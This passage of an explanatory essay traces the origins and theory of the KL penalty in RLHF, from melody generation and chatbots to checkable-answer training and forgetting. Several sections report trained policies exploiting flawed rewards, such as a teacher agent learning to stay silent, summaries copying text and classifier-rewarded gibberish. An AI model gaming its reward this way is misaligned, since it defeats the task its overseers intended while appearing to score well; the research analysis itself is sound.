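In the melody experiment, the Q-learning variant used only the log-prior part of the KL penalty, yet listeners liked its melodies about as much as those from Ψ-learning, which also included the entropy bonus. One reason may be that Jaques and colleagues sampled events with probability proportional to the exponential of the Q-value, rather than always playing the event with the highest Q-value. For the last note of a melody, the Q-value is log p plus the scaled reward, so this sampling gives exactly the probabilities of the full KL optimum. Earlier notes still differ, because Q-learning looks ahead only to the best next event, while Ψ-learning looks ahead to all of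 them. The listening test therefore compared two rather similar policies and is weak evidence about whether the entropy bonus matters.

### Who cited whom

The influence of control theory on RLHF is easy to document. Jaques and colleagues derived their 2017 method from the work of Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and Fox, and reused it for chatbots in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues credited both papers, and OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper credited the 2019 one.

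OpenAI's 2019 paper omits some of the earlier theory and cites none of the control theorists. It gives the formula for the optimal policy but no reference or derivation for it, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

The penalty in the picture games has a different origin, since Havrylov and Titov came to it through variational autoencoders. Lazaridou and colleagues took the penalty from Havrylov and Titov, and the term "language drift" from Lee and colleagues.

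OpenAI's 2019 paper does not cite Havrylov and Titov or the work on drift by Lewis and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' paper had appeared only days earlier, so its absence means little. But Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents had been public for two years and had been covered in newspapers. On this evidence, research on language drift encountered the same problem in parallel, with no documented influence on OpenAI's penalty.

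The two groups were connected, though. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Perez and colleagues on models that select evidence to convince a question-answering system. Cho and Kiela co-wrote both that paper and the drift paper, and Ethan Perez is thanked in the acknowledgements for comments. Informal influence is possible, but the citations don't show it.

OpenAI knew of a similar failure in summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues quote Paulus and colleagues' warning that optimising ROUGE alone can harm quality, but they use it to argue for replacing automatic scores with human feedback, not for the KL penalty.

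Lambert gives a slightly different history, in which the penalty "was first applied to dialogue agents". The citation for this is Sequence Tutor, as in the RLHF Book's lecture. The same sentence then cites the 2020 chatbot paper for KL control becoming a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models. Swapping the two citations would match each paper to its subject, but the order of events would still be wrong, because the penalty was used to generate melodies before it was used for dialogue. Dialogue was not the first text application either, since Miao and Blunsom's sentence compressor used a KL penalty in 2016. OpenAI's paper gives the correct order, listing the 2017 work under rewards from music theory and the 2019 work as an application of the same methods to dialogue.

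### Bayesian inference or protection against a bad reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley wrote in 2022 that the motivation for the KL penalty was not widely understood. They proposed viewing training as a Bayesian update of the pretrained model. On this view, reward alone is the wrong objective, because a generator should produce a distribution of outputs, not just the best one.

Parts of this reading are much older. Kappen and colleagues treated control as inference in 2009, and Havrylov and Titov called their language model a prior over messages. Jaques and colleagues discuss a 2016 translation method by Norouzi and colleagues that trained a model towards a distribution built from exponentiated rewards. The new claim in 2022 was that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

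Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, while some other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which defines a target distribution and then trains the model to match it, using the KL divergence in the opposite direction than RLHF does.

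The first half of the argument is too strong. Dessì and colleagues trained a captioner on reward without a KL term, and its captions became more useful to people. The second half does show that reinforcement learning is not necessary. But the target distribution in such methods usually includes the pretrained model, so the comparison supports keeping a prior more than it counts against using a reward.

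The Bayesian reading is more useful for diagnosing failures because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Ψ-learning and G-learning had the same target for melodies, so G-learning's out-of-key notes were a failure to reach it, which better optimisation would have fixed. OpenAI's summaries copied text because the labellers' choices rewarded copying, so the fault was in the target and better optimisation would not have helped.

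Defining the target distribution directly also helps with goals that concern a whole set of outputs. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of a model that should mention women in half of its texts. They argue that no reward for a single text can express this goal. That is true without a KL penalty, because a bonus for mentioning women pushes the share towards 100 per cent. With a KL penalty of weight β, a bonus can work if the trainer knows the prior's share. If women appear in 20 per cent of the prior's texts, a bonus of 1.39β multiplies the odds by four and brings the share to half. Methods that define the target directly fit the bonus automatically once the trainer specifies 50 per cent.

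Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also say it doesn't yet explain a regularity that Bai and colleagues (2022) observed, in which reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for π* gets part of the way. If rewards under the prior are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's gain in reward is

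gain = s · √(2 · KL)

At 2 nats the gain is two standard deviations, and at 8 nats it is four. But this equation relates the optimal policies for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured one policy as it trained. The equation doesn't explain why a policy should pass close to those optima during training.

The more common explanation is practical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that RLHF includes a KL penalty because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit errors in the reward model. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives this explanation alongside the formula for the optimal policy.

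The two explanations conflict only when the reward is correct. If the penalty exists to protect against errors in the reward, a correct reward makes it unnecessary, but under the Bayesian explanation the penalty is still needed to prevent collapse.

### How well the penalty protects

How much the penalty helps against a flawed reward depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty does not help when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases.

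The reason lies in the formula for π*, whose normaliser Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the prior's outputs. With normally distributed errors this average is finite, but with heavy-tailed errors it is infinite for every β, and so is the maximum of the objective. Real outputs have a maximum length, so both are finite in practice, but a policy can still exploit a rare, very large error while diverging little from the prior. For example, suppose one output in a million has a reward that is 1,000 too high. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points of reward, yet its KL divergence from the prior is only 0.08 nats.

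A policy can also exploit how divergence adds up over a long conversation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher, with the base Mixtral language model as its prior. They first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole episode.

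When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the prior, the agent exploited the reward model by learning to say nothing. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, when silence was unlikely under the prior. After a few silent turns, a language model gives more silence a high probability because it has learned to continue patterns. If the first empty reply has a probability of one in 20,000, it adds 9.9 nats, while a hundred later ones, each with a probability of 0.99, add only 1 nat in total. Sequence Tutor's G-learning melodies, which wandered out of key, may have had the same weakness.

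Stopping training early can limit divergence without an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which builds on the Bayesian reading, discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues on policies that over-optimise a reward model, and concludes that subtracting a penalty and stopping at a chosen divergence probably work about equally well. Lambert, however, writes that a larger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though training may take more steps. If early stopping does work as well as the penalty, a system trained without a penalty may still be constrained in much the same way.

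### Answers that a program can check

When a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, there is no reward model to exploit. Many newer systems trained this way omit the KL penalty, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept only a weak one. Omitting the penalty also saves computation, since the trainer no longer has to run every sample through a second model.

The penalty can obstruct learning if it is applied too evenly. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that wrote out additions step by step. They pretrained it on numbers of up to seven digits and then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

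Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit. The model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and after that mistake it never reached the right sum. With the standard penalty, the probability of the correct token at these points often rose and then fell back to its starting value.

Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was unsure. They multiplied each token's penalty by

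(1 − H/H_max)^k

Here H is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as H rises. If the model is certain, the weight is 1. If it is split evenly between two of 20 possible characters, the weight is 0.77 for k = 1 and 0.07 for k = 10. The model trained with the weighted penalty did much better on eight-digit sums.

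The experiment uses a small model on a simple task, and its main comparison includes no run without the penalty. The method also has no effect where the pretrained model is confident and wrong, as the overfitted network was in the Galician dance experiment. Still, the experiment shows that a penalty can keep a model from changing where it needs to, even when the reward is correct.

In theory, a correct right-or-wrong reward requires surprisingly little departure from the prior. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the prior restricted to correct answers. The KL divergence of that policy from the prior is

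log [ 1 / P(correct) ]

where P(correct) is the prior's success rate. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time can become right every time at a divergence of 1.6 nats, and one that is right once in a thousand tries needs 6.9. With a β of 0.001, which DeepSeek used, even the larger figure subtracts only 0.007 from a reward of 1. A penalty this small hardly affects the best achievable accuracy. It mainly determines how the policy divides its probability among the correct answers.

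The success of training without the penalty is weaker evidence against the Bayesian reading than it seems. It fits the view that the penalty protects against an unreliable reward, since researchers dropped the penalty where the reward became reliable. But the Bayesian reading predicts that correct answers will become less varied without the penalty, and accuracy doesn't measure variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also concede that only the best output matters in some tasks, and mathematics may be one of them. Testing their prediction would require comparing the range of correct solutions with and without the penalty.

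### What a model forgets without the penalty

Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop reinforcement learning from overwriting what a model had learned. Recent studies suggest that reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a penalty.

Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models followed directions through city streets. The models trained with compass directions such as "north" and were tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised per-step test accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

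Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), whose work Lambert also reviews, looked for a measure that predicts forgetting and found that how much performance the model lost on old tasks closely followed the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on prompts from the new task (R² = 0.96). Training on the model's own samples explained all of the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training. Lowering the probability of wrong answers, which supervised training doesn't do, made no noticeable difference.

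Their explanation is that a model already assigns fairly high probability to its own samples, so each update stays near the current policy. Supervised examples can be very different from anything the model would write.

Their study uses KL(p‖π), with the original model first, whereas the RLHF penalty uses KL(π‖p). The two are nearly equal for small changes, but they differ noticeably when a policy stops producing common outputs, as in the earlier example with three outputs. The RLHF penalty therefore doesn't directly limit the quantity that best predicted forgetting.

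Lambert also presents a theoretical argument from Chen and colleagues (2025). Supervised training minimises KL(target‖π), which makes the policy cover all of the new data and can take probability away from old skills. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), so it can shift towards good answers to the new task without changing the rest. But this derivation starts from the penalised objective, and π* contains the prior. Without a penalty that target doesn't exist, so the argument can't by itself explain why unpenalised training forgets little, a problem that Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation avoids.

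These findings seem to contradict the older cases, since OpenAI's gibberish and Lazaridou and colleagues' "camping camping" also came from policies that trained on their own samples. The reward probably explains the difference. The review classifier gave gibberish a high score, and a listener that trains alongside the speaker can learn to interpret almost anything. A garbled calculation seldom ends in the right sum, so a checker seldom rewards it. Training a policy on its own samples slows its departure from the prior, but can't stop it if moving away keeps earning more reward.

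Checkable answers therefore remove some of the original reasons for the penalty. The chatbot study used the penalty partly because recorded data couldn't correct overestimated values, a problem that doesn't arise when a model generates and checks fresh answers. There is also no learned reward model that could become unreliable as the policy's outputs move outside its valid range, although a program's tests can still be incomplete.

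The penalty still helps preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure. When a checker scores only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on variety, tone or whether a person can follow the reasoning. DeepSeek, for instance, had to reward consistent language separately.
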